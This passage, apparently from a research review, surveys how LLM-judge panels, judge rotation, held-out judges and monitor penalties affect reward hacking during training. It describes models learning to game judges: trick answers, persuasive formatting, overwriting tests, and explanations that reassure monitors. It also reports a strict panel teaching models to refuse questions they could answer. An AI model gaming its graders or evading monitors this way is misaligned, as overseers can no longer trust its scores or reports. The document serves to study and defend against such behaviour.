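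In later runs with a newer DeepSeek model, GPT-4o-mini rated 99.6% of the dropped answers higher than DeepSeek did. One such answer said doctors could override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, although the rubric required the opposite. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 out of 5 and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. Dropping disputed answers therefore mostly stops the model from learning from answers that the lenient judge overrates. It is milder than taking the minimum rating, because a disputed answer gets an average reward instead of a low one.

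The size of the gain is uncertain. On half of the HealthBench prompts, lowering the threshold from 30% to 25% of the scale cut the best panel's score from 36.5% to 23.5%, well below the 33.1% it reached without dropping anything. Such a large effect from such a small change suggests that results vary a lot between training runs. The paper's margins of error for HealthBench come from resampling prompts, so they don't cover that variation. On science questions with known answers, the best panel averaged 41.2% over five runs and the best single judge 40.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

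The runs also lasted only 100 steps. Gold scores in Yang and colleagues' runs took at least twice that long to peak, so 100 steps may be too few to show whether a panel prevents a later decline.

*EvoLM* (2026) trains language models using rubrics that a model has learned to write. It tested five ways of combining five small judges from four model families. Models trained with these panels scored 66.2% to 67.7%, compared with 69.3% when a single judge, Qwen3-1.7B, supplied the reward. But Qwen3-1.7B also graded the final models, which gave its own run an advantage, so the comparison is weak evidence against panels.

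### A doubt that five judges shared

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) shows that a panel can also do damage by rejecting good answers, whereas the danger in all the cases above was that it would accept bad ones. Yue and Vance trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a rejected answer. One of the graders was a panel of five judges from different developers, which accepted an answer if at least three of them did. Training with lenient judges leads a model to answer everything, so Yue and Vance made the panel strict enough to accept only 35% of the untrained model's answers.

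The panel was better than any of its members at telling right answers from wrong ones. But all the judges tended to doubt answers about the capitals of states that no longer exist, such as Yugoslavia. The 750 training questions included 12 about such capitals that the untrained model answered correctly, and the panel rejected 11 of the 12 answers for one model and 10 for the other. After training, on questions that had not appeared in training, the models refused to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had named correctly before. Training against single judges of the same strictness caused losses of 53% to 98%.

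Strictness accounts for only part of the loss. Yue and Vance also trained models with an answer key that rejected correct answers at random, often enough that the models said "I don't know" equally often overall. These models refused only 19% and 50% of the former capitals. In another test, they set the verdicts on the 12 answers by hand and left the rest of a strict grader's verdicts almost unchanged. Rejecting all 12 instead of none raised Llama's refusals from 31% to 97%.

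Using judges from five developers did not help because the judges tended to reject the same right answers. In a comparison of four of them, 76% to 88% of the right answers that each judge rejected were also rejected by at least two of the other three. A less strict panel might have done better. If the panel had accepted as many wrong answers as moderately strict single judges did, it would have rejected only two of the 12 answers for one model and four for the other, but Yue and Vance did not train with such a panel.

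Overall accuracy and refusal rate hardly reveal this kind of damage, because the models refuse more questions of one type and fewer of others. It shows up only when refusals are counted separately for each type.

### Why the results differ

The studies vary in what makes the panel members different, how long training lasts, how the verdicts are combined and who checks the outcome.

| Study | How members differ | Check | Result of using a panel |
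|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | Fine-tuning seed | Gold judge that labelled the training data | No decline in best of K with strict rules; PPO also needs a distance penalty |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Pretraining or fine-tuning seed | Larger reward model and PaLM 2 | Later and smaller decline; shared failures remain |
| Rentschler and Roberts | Model family | Answer key | Late collapse, as with one judge |
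| Liu, Harrington and colleagues | Developer | Outside judge; answer key for science | Small gain on medicine for the best panel; none established on science |
| *EvoLM* | Family and size | The single-judge run's own judge | Lower scores than with one judge |
| Yue and Vance | Developer | Answer key and audit by a stronger model | Same lost category as with one judge |

Only Eisenstein and colleagues isolated the source of diversity, and they found that greater diversity helped. The studies with judges from several families changed the number, quality and origin of the judges together. Afrin and Shihab recommend varying the number of judges separately from the source of their differences, and measuring how much the judges' errors overlap on outputs from the system being trained. None of the studies of prompted judges has done this.

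Short runs make both panels and single judges look successful. If Rentschler and Roberts had stopped soon after accuracy passed 90%, they would have reported a success for the panel, but the single evaluator would have looked just as successful.

The combination rule probably matters most when the panel's members make large, separate errors. Strict rules helped Coste and colleagues' tiny reward models, especially when the labels were noisy, and worked slightly better for Eisenstein and colleagues' smaller models on the Reddit task.

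A recent experiment similar to Coste and colleagues' gives less support to strict rules. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) used human preference labels and panels of four 1.1-billion-parameter reward models to train language models with PPO. GPT-4.1 nano then compared the results with those of a merged reward model that they propose. The merged model won more often than it lost, by 15 percentage points against a single reward model, 4 against a panel using the mean, 10 against one using the variance penalty and 17 against one using the minimum. By this indirect comparison, the mean was the best panel rule and the minimum was no better than a single reward model. Each panel also took four times as long as a single reward model to score an answer.

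The results also depend on the type of check. Eisenstein and colleagues found more hacking when the outside judge had not learned from the training judges' data. The clearest failures, a collapse in accuracy and the loss of a category of knowledge, appeared in the two studies that checked general factual or arithmetic answers against known correct answers.

### Delay or prevention

On this evidence, panels delay overfitting but do not reliably prevent it. Coste and colleagues came closest to preventing it with best-of-K, but their result holds only up to 12,500 candidates and for reward models whose errors came largely from random seeds and noisy labels. With PPO, the same panels also needed a distance penalty.

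A panel delays overfitting for longer when its members share less of their error. In Eisenstein and colleagues' conversation runs, the panel whose members had different pretraining scored best with half the distance penalty that worked best for a single reward model. In the arithmetic runs, four evaluators from different families did not prevent the late collapse. A panel can therefore justify a longer search, but the search still needs a limit.

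## Rotating judges between matches and over time

A panel whose members never change is still a fixed target. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post by Google DeepMind researchers, reports that a single model trained directly on a language model's verdicts learned to exploit its judge in every set-up they tried. The researchers suspect that strong optimisation will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward unless something in the training process prevents it. Their remedy is debate between models. A simpler idea is to rotate judges, changing the judge before the optimiser has had time to fit it.

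Developers can draw a new judge for every match or batch, keep one judge for a whole generation or training period, or retire a judge once the optimiser exploits it. Fast rotation is a way of averaging the judges that takes little compute, while slow rotation lets the system fit each judge in turn.

### A new judge for every match

If a program picks one of J judges at random for each output, every judge has a 1/J chance of supplying the score. The expected score is therefore the mean of the J scores, the same as a panel's, for the price of one call. The drawback is extra noise:

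variance of one verdict = average variance within judges + variance between judges

If one of the three judges is drawn at random for each match, the exploit that one judge preferred in 90% of matches and the other two each preferred in 45% has an expected win rate of 60%. A single verdict therefore has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, of which 0.195 comes from each judge's own variation between matches and 0.045 from differences between the judges. Over 300 independent matches, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points. More matches would reduce this error but not the expected win rate, so the optimiser would still keep the exploit, as it would under the panel mean.

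A plain mean of the judges' scores gives more influence to a judge that uses a wide range of scores than to one that uses a narrow range. Rotation avoids this when the optimiser uses only the order of the answers, or when GRPO divides each group's scores by their spread.

### One judge for all the answers being compared

Drawing a separate judge for each answer in a GRPO group would be a mistake. Suppose eight answers are equally good, but a lenient judge gives four of them 8 and a strict judge gives the other four 6. After GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, the first four have adjusted scores of +1 and the others −1. Training would then make the first four more probable only because the lenient judge scored them. If one judge scored all eight, subtracting the average would remove the effect of its leniency.

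Differences this large occurred in *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), where several judges scored one model's answers to the same questions and the judges' averages ranged from Claude Sonnet 4.6's 5.99 to Llama 3.3 70B's 8.39. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that random error in an answer's score can reverse the direction of its update once the error is about as large as the answer's true distance from the group average.

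Rubric dropout has the same problem, and its solution also works for judges. Yang and colleagues compute the random seed from the prompt's identifier and the training step, so the criteria are the same for all answers to a prompt. A program can pick the judge from such a seed without storing a schedule.

In an Elo tournament, the same judge compares both answers in a match, so its strictness affects both equally. But the candidates also need the same mix of judges across their matches. If a candidate with the exploit plays 12 matches with randomly drawn judges, the judge that favours the exploit decides four of them on average. In about one tournament in 15, that judge decides at least seven, and with exactly seven, the candidate's expected win rate is 71%.

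### Taking turns instead of drawing lots

Giving each judge an equal number of matches removes this luck. In the 300-match example, using the judges in turn eliminates the 0.045 and lowers the standard error from 2.8 to 2.5 points, with no extra calls.

Zhu and colleagues analyse this round-robin method for benchmark scores. They split each score into the model's average under the whole panel, the difficulty of the scenario, the variation between the model's answers to the same scenario (with variance G), the judge's offset from the panel average (variance D), and a remainder (variance R). The table gives the variance of a model's benchmark score with n scenarios, B judge calls per scenario and J judges. It leaves out scenario difficulty, which affects all four methods equally.

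| Assignment | Variance | Rank correlation with full panel | Wrong model in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge throughout | D + (G + R) / (nB) | 0.716 | 51% |
| Random judge for each answer | (G + D + R) / (nB) | 0.955 | 33% |
| All judges on each answer | (J × G + R) / (nB) | 0.969 | 27% |
| Judges in turn | (G + R) / (nB) | 0.980 | 20% |

If one judge scores every answer, adding scenarios cannot reduce D. Having all J judges score each answer removes D, but the same number of calls then covers only 1/J as many answers, so the variation between answers counts J times as much. Rotating the judges avoids both problems, though a small imbalance remains if the number of calls isn't a multiple of J.

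The last two columns come from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions scored from 1 to 10. Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each wrote ten answers per question and judged all the answers, including their own. From these verdicts, Zhu and colleagues drew 5,000 samples of five calls per question for each method. "Wrong" here means different from the full panel's choice.

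Three different models came first depending on the judge, and Qwen tied for first when it was the judge, although the panel ranked it last. With one answer and one judge per question, the judges' offsets made up more than 94% of the variance in a model's score. Having the judges take turns left 27% to 40% less variance than assigning them at random, depending on the model. Errors about which model came first are less serious than they look, because the full panel put the top two only 0.03 points apart.

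Most of the improvement comes from using several judges rather than one. For Qwen's score, the formulas give a standard deviation of about 0.98 points with one judge throughout, 0.08 with judges assigned at random and 0.07 with judges taking turns.

The other benchmark, MindEval, has 50 simulated therapy sessions of ten turns each, scored from 1 to 5. The variation between answers was mostly smaller there, and the judges' offsets were the largest component for most models. By the same formulas, using the judges in turn instead of drawing them at random removes 34% to 76% of the variance. But the models were far enough apart that, at five calls per session, every method with several judges put the right model first in all samples, while a single judge failed to do so in 20%. Gemini was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval, so a correction for strictness on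 one task may be wrong on another.

These experiments test the method only for evaluating five finished models, which never learned from the verdicts. The method's main benefit matters less in GRPO when one judge scores the whole group, because GRPO already removes the effect of that judge's strictness. Taking turns also aims to reproduce the panel mean, including any bias that the judges share.

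Zhu and colleagues recommend shuffling the scenarios first, in case their order matches the judges' turns. Training also requires reshuffling before each pass through the data. Otherwise, if three judges take turns over 3,000 prompts, each prompt gets the same judge on every pass, and the system can fit that judge on those prompts.

### The one direct test

Only one published experiment appears to compare rotating judge models during training with using one judge or a panel. *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 3 8B with four reward models of 7 billion parameters each. The model wrote 30 answers per prompt, a reward model ranked them, and training made the preferred answers more probable. One version drew a reward model at random for each batch of 16 prompts, and another used the four in a set order.

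LASeR chooses the reward model for each batch. It favours the one whose preferences the language model has learned most easily on similar prompts, while sometimes trying the others. The table gives average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks with known answers.

| Source of the reward | Accuracy | Training iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Best-ranked single reward model | 74.87% | 10 |
| Mean of the four scores | 73.65% | 10 |
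| Random reward model for each batch | 74.74% | 25 |
| Reward models in a set order | 74.95% | 25 |
| Pairs on which the four agree most | 75.41% | 10 |
| LASeR's choice | 76.32% | 10 |

Both rotations did about as well as the best single reward model and slightly better than the mean of the reward models' scores. The main results come from single runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point are weak evidence. The mean may have done worse because the scores were on different scales.

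Rotating judges in a set order also took about three times as long to converge as LASeR, while training with the mean took about twice as long. Rotation therefore didn't use less compute overall, even though it used less per answer.

GPT-4o compared the finished models on open-ended chat. LASeR's model won 56% of comparisons against the model trained with the best single reward model, 71% against the one trained with reward models in a set order, 73% against the one trained with their mean, and 78% against the one trained with reward models drawn at random. This indirect comparison suggests that the best single reward model did better than either rotation. GPT-4o played no part in training, but the experiment provides little evidence on whether rotation reduces overfitting, because these final comparisons don't show how the training and held-out ratings diverged over time. LASeR's rule could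 even favour an exploitable judge if that judge's errors are easy to learn.

### One judge per generation or period

Slower rotation gives each judge a longer turn, which invites the hope that later judges will undo what an earlier one got wrong. The three judges from the earlier example show why they may not. The first prefers the exploit with odds of 9 to 1 (90%), and each of the others with odds of 0.82 to 1 (45%). Suppose that each judge's period multiplies the odds that a candidate carries the exploit by that judge's odds of preferring it. Over a full cycle, the odds are multiplied by

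9 × 0.82 × 0.82 ≈ 6

An exploit in 1% of candidates would reach about 6% after one cycle, 27% after two and 69% after three. The order of the judges makes no difference. The real improvement in that example, which the first judge disliked and the others favoured, would multiply its odds by only 3.6. To stop the exploit, the two other judges would each have to prefer it in fewer than a quarter of matches, because milder objections wouldn't cancel one judge's strong preference.

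Real runs can do worse if all ten prompts in a population carry the exploit when the judge changes. The next judge then has no prompt without it to select, so the exploit remains until a mutation removes it. The same happens in GRPO when every answer in a group uses the exploit, because GRPO subtracts the group average from each score, and that average then includes the penalty.

A system may also forget real qualities that the current judge doesn't notice. *RHyVE* (2026) studies switches between reward functions during training, though these are generated formulas, not judges. It treats the ways of switching as trade-offs between stability and retention, with no guarantee of a safe switch. In the worst case, each period undoes the previous one and the system repeats the same changes without improving. This would show up if every judge rated the checkpoints from the end of each period. Each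 judge's ratings would peak at the end of its own period but wouldn't rise from one cycle to the next.

The right length for a period is hard to set in advance, because a timetable that suits one run could be far too slow for another. In Wang's arithmetic runs, four runs used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and 7-billion-parameter judge and differed only in their random seeds. The fooled fraction reached 0.5 after 51, 88 and 90 steps in three of them and hadn't reached it after 150 in the fourth. With the weakest Qwen judge, the fraction reached 0.5 after only about 20 steps.

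Switching judges at the first sign of exploitation can also sacrifice further gains in accuracy. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, the fooled fraction passed 0.3 before accuracy on the training samples peaked, although much of the gain still to come was from more consistent sampling.

*The Agent That Learned to Hedge* (2026) recommends changing the judge every quarter because a team's edits to its prompts gradually fit the judge's quirks. The concern is reasonable, but the number of edits in a quarter can vary widely, and the advice isn't based on a reported test.

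### Ratings that outlast their judge

Changing judges causes a separate problem for Elo ratings that update after every match, because the ratings still reflect old verdicts. Suppose the exploit earned a rating of 382 under the first judge, against opponents rated 0. The next judge prefers it in only 45% of matches, which corresponds to a rating of −35. With K = 32 and the opponents' ratings fixed, the exploit's rating takes about 28 matches on average to fall below 100. Meanwhile, a new prompt that enters with an average rating has to compete against a rating that the current judge would not have given.

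The simplest fix is to keep a separate rating for each judge and take the median of the ratings. When the judges formed a panel, the median filtered out this exploit and kept the real improvement. Rotation would avoid the mean's weakness while still using one judge per match. However, each rating would rest on fewer matches. With 300 matches split between three judges, a rating near an even win rate has a standard error of about 35 points, compared with 20 if one judge had decided them all.

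If the answers from the old matches are still available, the new judge can rate those matches too. This takes extra judge calls but puts old and new candidates on the same scale.

### Retiring an exploited judge

Replacing a judge can remove a known exploit. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a model that researchers were training to decline unanswerable questions without losing its ability to answer others. The model learned a style of headers, bullet points, bold text and "Key context" sections that led the judge, GPT-4o, to mark wrong answers as correct. The researchers later replaced GPT-4o with a simpler judge, and the behaviour never reappeared in later models, data mixtures or prompts. This is one case without a controlled comparison, and the new judge may have had weaknesses of its own.

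Retraining the judge on the system's latest outputs is a more general approach. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested it over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the current 410-million-parameter language model answered 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold judge labelled pairs of answers. The researchers then trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on those labels and trained the language model against it for 6,000 steps. They ran most versions with eight different random seeds.

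The gap between the reward model and the gold judge narrowed with each round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the language model had moved far from its starting point, at a KL divergence of about 200. In the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive at such distances in the versions that restarted each round from the original language model. But the gains faded after three rounds, and every version still showed some overfitting after four.

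Reward models trained on the labels from all rounds outperformed those trained on only the newest labels or on a sample of fixed size. Averaging the reward models from all rounds did not clearly beat using the latest one. *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (2025) also supports mixing old and new data. It found that judges trained on older models' answers usually had difficulty with newer models' answers, while judges trained on newer answers had less difficulty with older ones. Continual training gave a better balance than training on only stronger or only weaker answers.

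Restarting each round from the original language model was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's model instead, it overfitted again in the second round and didn't recover, with an average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth. Starting partway between the original and previous models worked better on average but didn't rescue the worst runs. So a developer who retires a judge should usually also return the model to a checkpoint from before the exploit.

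The experiment's setup gave retraining an advantage, because the gold judge that defined quality also labelled the new data. Each round therefore added new information about the standard being measured. Without such labels from people or a better judge, retraining may only produce different errors. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a system and its judge can adapt to each other and settle on a new form of reward hacking that is harder to detect.

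Every replacement also interrupts the record of progress. In Zhu and colleagues' data, changing the judge from Llama 3.3 to GPT-5.2 would have lowered Qwen's average by 2.3 points with no change in Qwen. Before the change, both judges should rate the same stored answers from the starting checkpoint, the current one and the frozen opponents. Shifting one judge's score curve to meet the other's corrects for a difference in strictness but not in sensitivity, so plotting the curves separately is safer. A held-out judge that stays the same throughout gives a continuous record, so it shouldn't replace the retired judge.

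### Changing the judge's instructions

The easiest way to rotate judges is to keep the same model and change its prompt. *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentTune, a software library for training agents. The library draws a judge prompt at random for each call so that a system can't fit one fixed wording. The paper offers this as a defence against reward hacking but reports no test of it. If each call scores a single answer, competing answers may be scored with different prompts, which breaks the rule that they need the same judge. AgentTune's other mode avoids this problem by ranking all the attempts at a task in one call.

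Rewording the judge's instructions can stop an exploit that depends on the old wording, such as repeating a phrase from the criteria. It is less likely to remove preferences that the judge model has under any instructions, such as for a confident tone or tidy formatting. If five wordings produce errors with a correlation of 0.8, they are equivalent to only 1.2 independent judges. Rubric dropout, the closest method that has been properly tested, slowed the decline in gold scores but did not stop it.

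The labelled answers used to measure a panel's independence can also test whether a judge's errors change with its prompt. If the errors barely change, rotating prompts gives the optimiser almost the same target every time.

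## Running the defences together and responding to a widening gap

Training panels, rotations and held-out checks all draw on the same small pool of good judges and the same budget, so a developer has to plan them together. The developer should make most of the decisions before the run, including what to do if the training and held-out judges' ratings diverge.

### Auditing the judges before the run

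A judge can rank ordinary answers well and still accept absurd ones, and optimisation favours the outputs that a judge wrongly accepts. Software testers look for such faults by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many strange inputs. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, recommends doing this to the checkers that supply training rewards. The developer runs a permissive and a stricter version of the same checker and inspects the outputs on which they differ. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a language model from Xiaomi, describes a similar adversarial screening of coding tasks, which found many exploits that the developers had not seen during training.

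The direction of a judge's errors also matters. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), models exploited checkers that accepted too much, while checkers that rejected too much only weakened the training signal. The paper therefore advises erring on the strict side, but its tests cover only one kind of rule-based task and one small model. Strictness can also do harm, since models trained with Yue and Vance's strict panel learned to withhold answers they knew.

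A list of flaws doesn't show which one the optimiser will find. Lyu, Zhao and Qin tested a way to predict this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, published in November 2026. For each known trick, they calculate

exposure = answers per step × share of answers using the trick × share of those that the judge accepts

Suppose training uses 256 answers per step. A trick that appears in 1% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about 1.5 rewards per step. A trick that appears in 3% of answers and fools the judge 30% of the time earns about 2.3, so the model should exploit the second trick first, even though it fools the judge less often.

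The study covered 14 tricks, such as answering with only "{" or "Thought process:". The researchers measured acceptance rates by having each of seven judges compare such answers with the correct ones on 471 mathematics problems. They also sampled 4,000 of the starting model's answers, about 5% of what one training run generates, to find how often it used each trick. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO.

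A trick took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. The trick with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the one that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. The researchers also recorded predictions for six runs with two tricks each, and all six were right. A judge's accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model would exploit it. On hard problems, the model exploited a 97.9% accurate judge in all three runs, but a related 93.3% accurate judge in only one of three.

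Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. Few answers to these problems earn a reward, so when a trick is accepted, GRPO gives it about 2.6 times the advantage it gets on easy ones. The audit should therefore sample the hardest prompts in the training set.

When Lyu and colleagues blocked the winning trick in two runs, another took hold only 10 or 20 steps later than the first had. If several tricks have high exposure, choosing another judge is therefore safer than blocking the worst trick.

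The method ranks only tricks the developer already knows. A developer using it would have had no warning of the plausible wrong answers in Wang's arithmetic runs, which had no common pattern to count. The untrained model also used the 14 tricks in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so the researchers had to add them to its fine-tuning data.

Predicting when exploitation will start is harder. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems and found that the onset depended on the training settings and chance as well as the starting model's tendency to cheat. Their simulator predicted the onset better than five real runs with the same settings did, but a developer without such a tool still needs an alarm.

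### Assigning the roles

Suppose the audit leaves four usable judges from four families. Putting three on the training panel would leave only one to check the run. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, close to Kohli's average between families, three judges are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones and two are equivalent to 1.43. The third judge adds little to the panel, so it is more useful outside it. Two judges can then supply the reward, together or in turn, while the third is used to steer the run and the fourth stays sealed.

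Tasks with known answers also need to be split into two groups before the run. Some can go into the reward, since a few known answers kept Rentschler and Roberts's model stable. The rest should serve only as a check.

*SeekJudge* (2026) applies such a check to agents that operate desktop software. A reward model judged every training attempt, and a rule-based program separately checked whether the agent had succeeded. Over 75 steps, the reward model's pass rate rose more than the program's, by an average of 25.0 points when the reward model was CUAJudge, 4.2 when it was SeekJudge and 2.9 when it was OS-Themis. OS-Themis passed fewer attempts than the program throughout, so its small inflation was visible only in the change over time.

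People should read the outputs on which the training and held-out judges disagree, and a random sample of the rest.

### What the checks cost

A prompt optimiser that runs for 30 generations of 200 matches needs 6,000 verdicts with one training judge or with rotation, and 18,000 with a panel of three. If a held-out judge checks 200 matches at the start and after every fifth generation, it gives 1,400 verdicts over seven checks. If each of those verdicts costs 20 times as much as a training verdict, the checks cost as much as 28,000 training verdicts.

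The checks are then the largest expense, at 82% of the combined cost with rotation and 61% with the panel. The training judges must also rate the same pairs, which adds 1,400 cheap verdicts for one judge or 4,200 for three. Judging every pair in both orders doubles the costs and the number of verdicts.

Running fewer matches saves money but soon makes the gap too uncertain to interpret. The table uses the win rates and margin-of-error formula from the earlier worked example, in which the gap was 136 Elo points. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two judges' verdicts at each checkpoint.

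| Matches per check | Held-out verdicts | Cost in training verdicts | 95% margin, independent | 95% margin, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 350 | 7,000 | ±207 | ±147 |
| 100 | 700 | 14,000 | ±146 | ±104 |
| 200 | 1,400 | 28,000 | ±104 | ±74 |
| 400 | 2,800 | 56,000 | ±73 | ±52 |

With 50 matches, even a gap of 136 points could be luck.

Extra matches reduce the margin most when they are added to the first check, because every later gap is calculated by subtracting that starting reading. Doubling the matches in the first check alone adds 200 held-out verdicts and reduces the independent margin from 104 points to 92. Spreading those 200 verdicts over all seven checks would reduce it only to 97.

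A developer can also save money by storing the answers from every fifth generation but rating only those from every tenth. If the gap starts to widen, the developer can have the held-out judge rate the skipped answers to find out when the widening began.

The sealed judge needs its own budget. If it costs the same as the held-out judge and compares the first and last checkpoints using 1,000 matches for each, it adds as much to the bill as 40,000 training verdicts. The measured gain then has a margin of error of about 31 points.

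### Setting the alarm

The developer should write down in advance how large a gap, over how many readings, will trigger the alarm. Otherwise each bad reading is easy to explain away as noise.

With 200 matches per check and correlated verdicts, 74 points is a natural threshold. If there is no real gap, a single reading has a 2.5% chance of exceeding it, and about one run in ten would give a false alarm over the six readings after the start. Requiring two readings in a row above the threshold reduces this to about one run in fifty at most. With a real gap of 136 points, each reading would still exceed the threshold about 95% of the time. Waiting for the second reading delays the alarm by five generations.

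Consecutive readings give less protection against false alarms than they seem to, because they are all compared with the same starting reading. If that reading was unlucky, every later gap is too large. The first response to an alarm should therefore be to run more matches for both the starting checkpoint and the suspect one.

A fall in the held-out rating should trigger a separate alarm, because low sensitivity in the held-out judge can't explain it. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated a rule that stops a training job after a set number of consecutive falls in a held-out score and keeps the best checkpoint. In 60% of the simulated reinforcement learning jobs, the score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell, while in the rest it rose until the end.

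When triggered by two consecutive falls, the rule caught 99% of the declining jobs and stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. It was almost useless when it required four falls, because checking every 15% of the run left too few readings after the peak. The rule also did worse with noise, catching only 70% of the declining jobs and stopping 14% of the healthy ones at the highest noise level.

The simulation left out a common case, in which the run levels off. If seven readings differ only by chance, the probability that they include two consecutive falls is 60%. Stopping such a run loses little, but the two falls alone aren't evidence of overfitting. To count as evidence, the fall from the peak should exceed the margin of error, preferably after the held-out judge has rated the peak checkpoint again on new prompts.

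### Testing detection with planted biases

In an ordinary run, nobody knows exactly when exploitation began, so it is hard to tell whether an alarm came on time. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with CHERRL, a test environment that adds a known bias to the reward. One judge scores each answer normally. A second judge checks for a chosen feature, such as particular words, a friendly closing or self-praise, and adds a bonus of 0.5 if it finds it. The model receives only the total, but the researchers can track the two parts separately.

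They trained Qwen3-4B with eight combinations of task and bias, and it exploited the bias in six. They dated the onset of exploitation to the first step at which both the average bonus and the share of highest-scoring answers containing the planted feature met set thresholds. Trying 12 pairs of thresholds moved the onset by at most 14 steps in four of those six runs, but by 46 and 142 steps in the other two, where exploitation grew gradually.

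The onsets ranged from step 68 to step 478. The model tended to find a bias sooner when the feature was already associated with good answers early in training. Self-praise wasn't, and it took more than 450 steps on both tasks. It still did damage on the medical task, where the model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

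Wang, Hao and colleagues then tested whether an AI agent could find the onset from the training log alone. The log contained the prompts, answers, total scores and rubrics, but not the bonus. The best version of their agent detected exploitation in all six runs, and its estimate of the onset was off from the reference step by 20 steps on average, for about five cents a run. General-purpose coding agents were off by 33 to 70 steps on average. Simpler monitors that looked at three answers from each of 16 fixed steps missed the exploitation in three of the six runs, and showing them the scores didn't help.

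These results are more useful for investigating an alarm than for raising one. The agent had the complete log, so it could compare early answers with the fully developed habit. All six runs contained exploitation, so the test could not measure false alarms.

The successful searches suggest a procedure that a person can also follow. The person first looks for a repeated habit in late, high-scoring answers, then counts how often it appears at a few widely spaced checkpoints, and then closely reads answers from around the point where it starts to become more common. This procedure doesn't require verdicts from the held-out judge.

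### Stopping, rolling back and replacing the judge

If running more matches and reading the outputs confirm the alarm, the simplest response is to stop training and keep the checkpoint that the held-out judge rated highest. In the budget example, that judge only chooses among seven checkpoints, so little information leaks. The sealed judge measures the final result.

To continue the run instead, the developer should go back to a checkpoint from before the habit spread and change whatever rewarded it, or the optimiser will probably find the exploit again.

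Fine-tuning a restored model on outputs from the failed run can also reintroduce the exploit, so anyone who does this should filter the outputs first. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied a model that had learned to cheat from examples in its fine-tuning data. When they removed those examples and repeated the same reinforcement learning, cheating stayed near zero throughout.

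If the training judge caused the problem, an unused judge can replace it. The held-out judge is a candidate because it has already detected the exploit, but if it becomes the training judge, the run needs another judge outside the optimisation.

### Penalising the exploit

A penalty is meant to save the run without changing the judge. A monitor, which may be a second language model, checks for exploits and lowers the reward when it detects one. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, November 2026) reports a detailed test of this approach. Qwen3-4B was trained on programming problems with a loophole that let it replace the tests with its own, with ten runs per setting. The monitors were a language-model judge and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations.

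| Intervention | Result on the programming problems |
|---|---|
| No monitor | All runs exploited the loophole |
| Penalty from the judge or the probe | Most runs still exploited it |
| Dropping flagged answers from training | No benefit with the judge; with the probe, the model stopped learning to disguise its activations but still exploited the loophole |
| Dropping every true exploit, using ground truth | Four of ten runs still exploited the loophole |
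| Heavier penalty or lower threshold for flagging | Less exploitation, but 40% of runs collapsed at double weight when the penalty grew with the monitor's score |
| Lighter penalty or higher threshold | Exploitation continued |
| Stronger judge | The model solved 19.4% of problems after training with GLM 5.1, compared with 12.7% with Qwen3 235B |
| Judge that reasons before its verdict | Qwen3 235B ended training more accurate, GLM 5.1 less accurate |
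| Easier problems, no monitor | 60% of runs exploited the loophole |

Dropping true exploits from training did not stop the model from trying to replace the tests. Some answers replaced the tests but also solved the problem, and others tried to replace them and failed. Neither kind counted as a true exploit, so both stayed in training and reinforced the behaviour.

The monitors' accuracy before training didn't predict how well they worked. Artificial monitors that were 70% or 90% accurate and made mistakes at random matched or beat real monitors that were at least as accurate. A model can't learn to exploit random mistakes, but it can learn which explanations reassure a judge. Under the language-model judge, the share of exploits followed by an explanation of the code rose from 5% to 29%.

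Combining several changes worked better than a plain penalty. On medical questions, Wong and colleagues combined a lower threshold, easier problems and a stronger judge, and the model agreed with patients' wrong guesses no more often than a model trained without the loophole. On short biographies, the same combination cut the rate of answers padded with invented facts by 86 percentage points, compared with 9 for the probe.

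They also recommend curriculum learning, which usually means starting with easier problems. But Deng and colleagues found that going from easy to hard made exploitation worse, so replacing some hard problems looks safer than postponing them.

### Adding ground-truth cases once exploitation has begun

A reliable check is a better basis for a penalty than a judge's suspicion. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same programming loophole but started from a checkpoint at which 24% of the answers were already exploits. A full set of tests could identify the exploits, but the researchers limited its use to a third of the answers that the weak check accepted.

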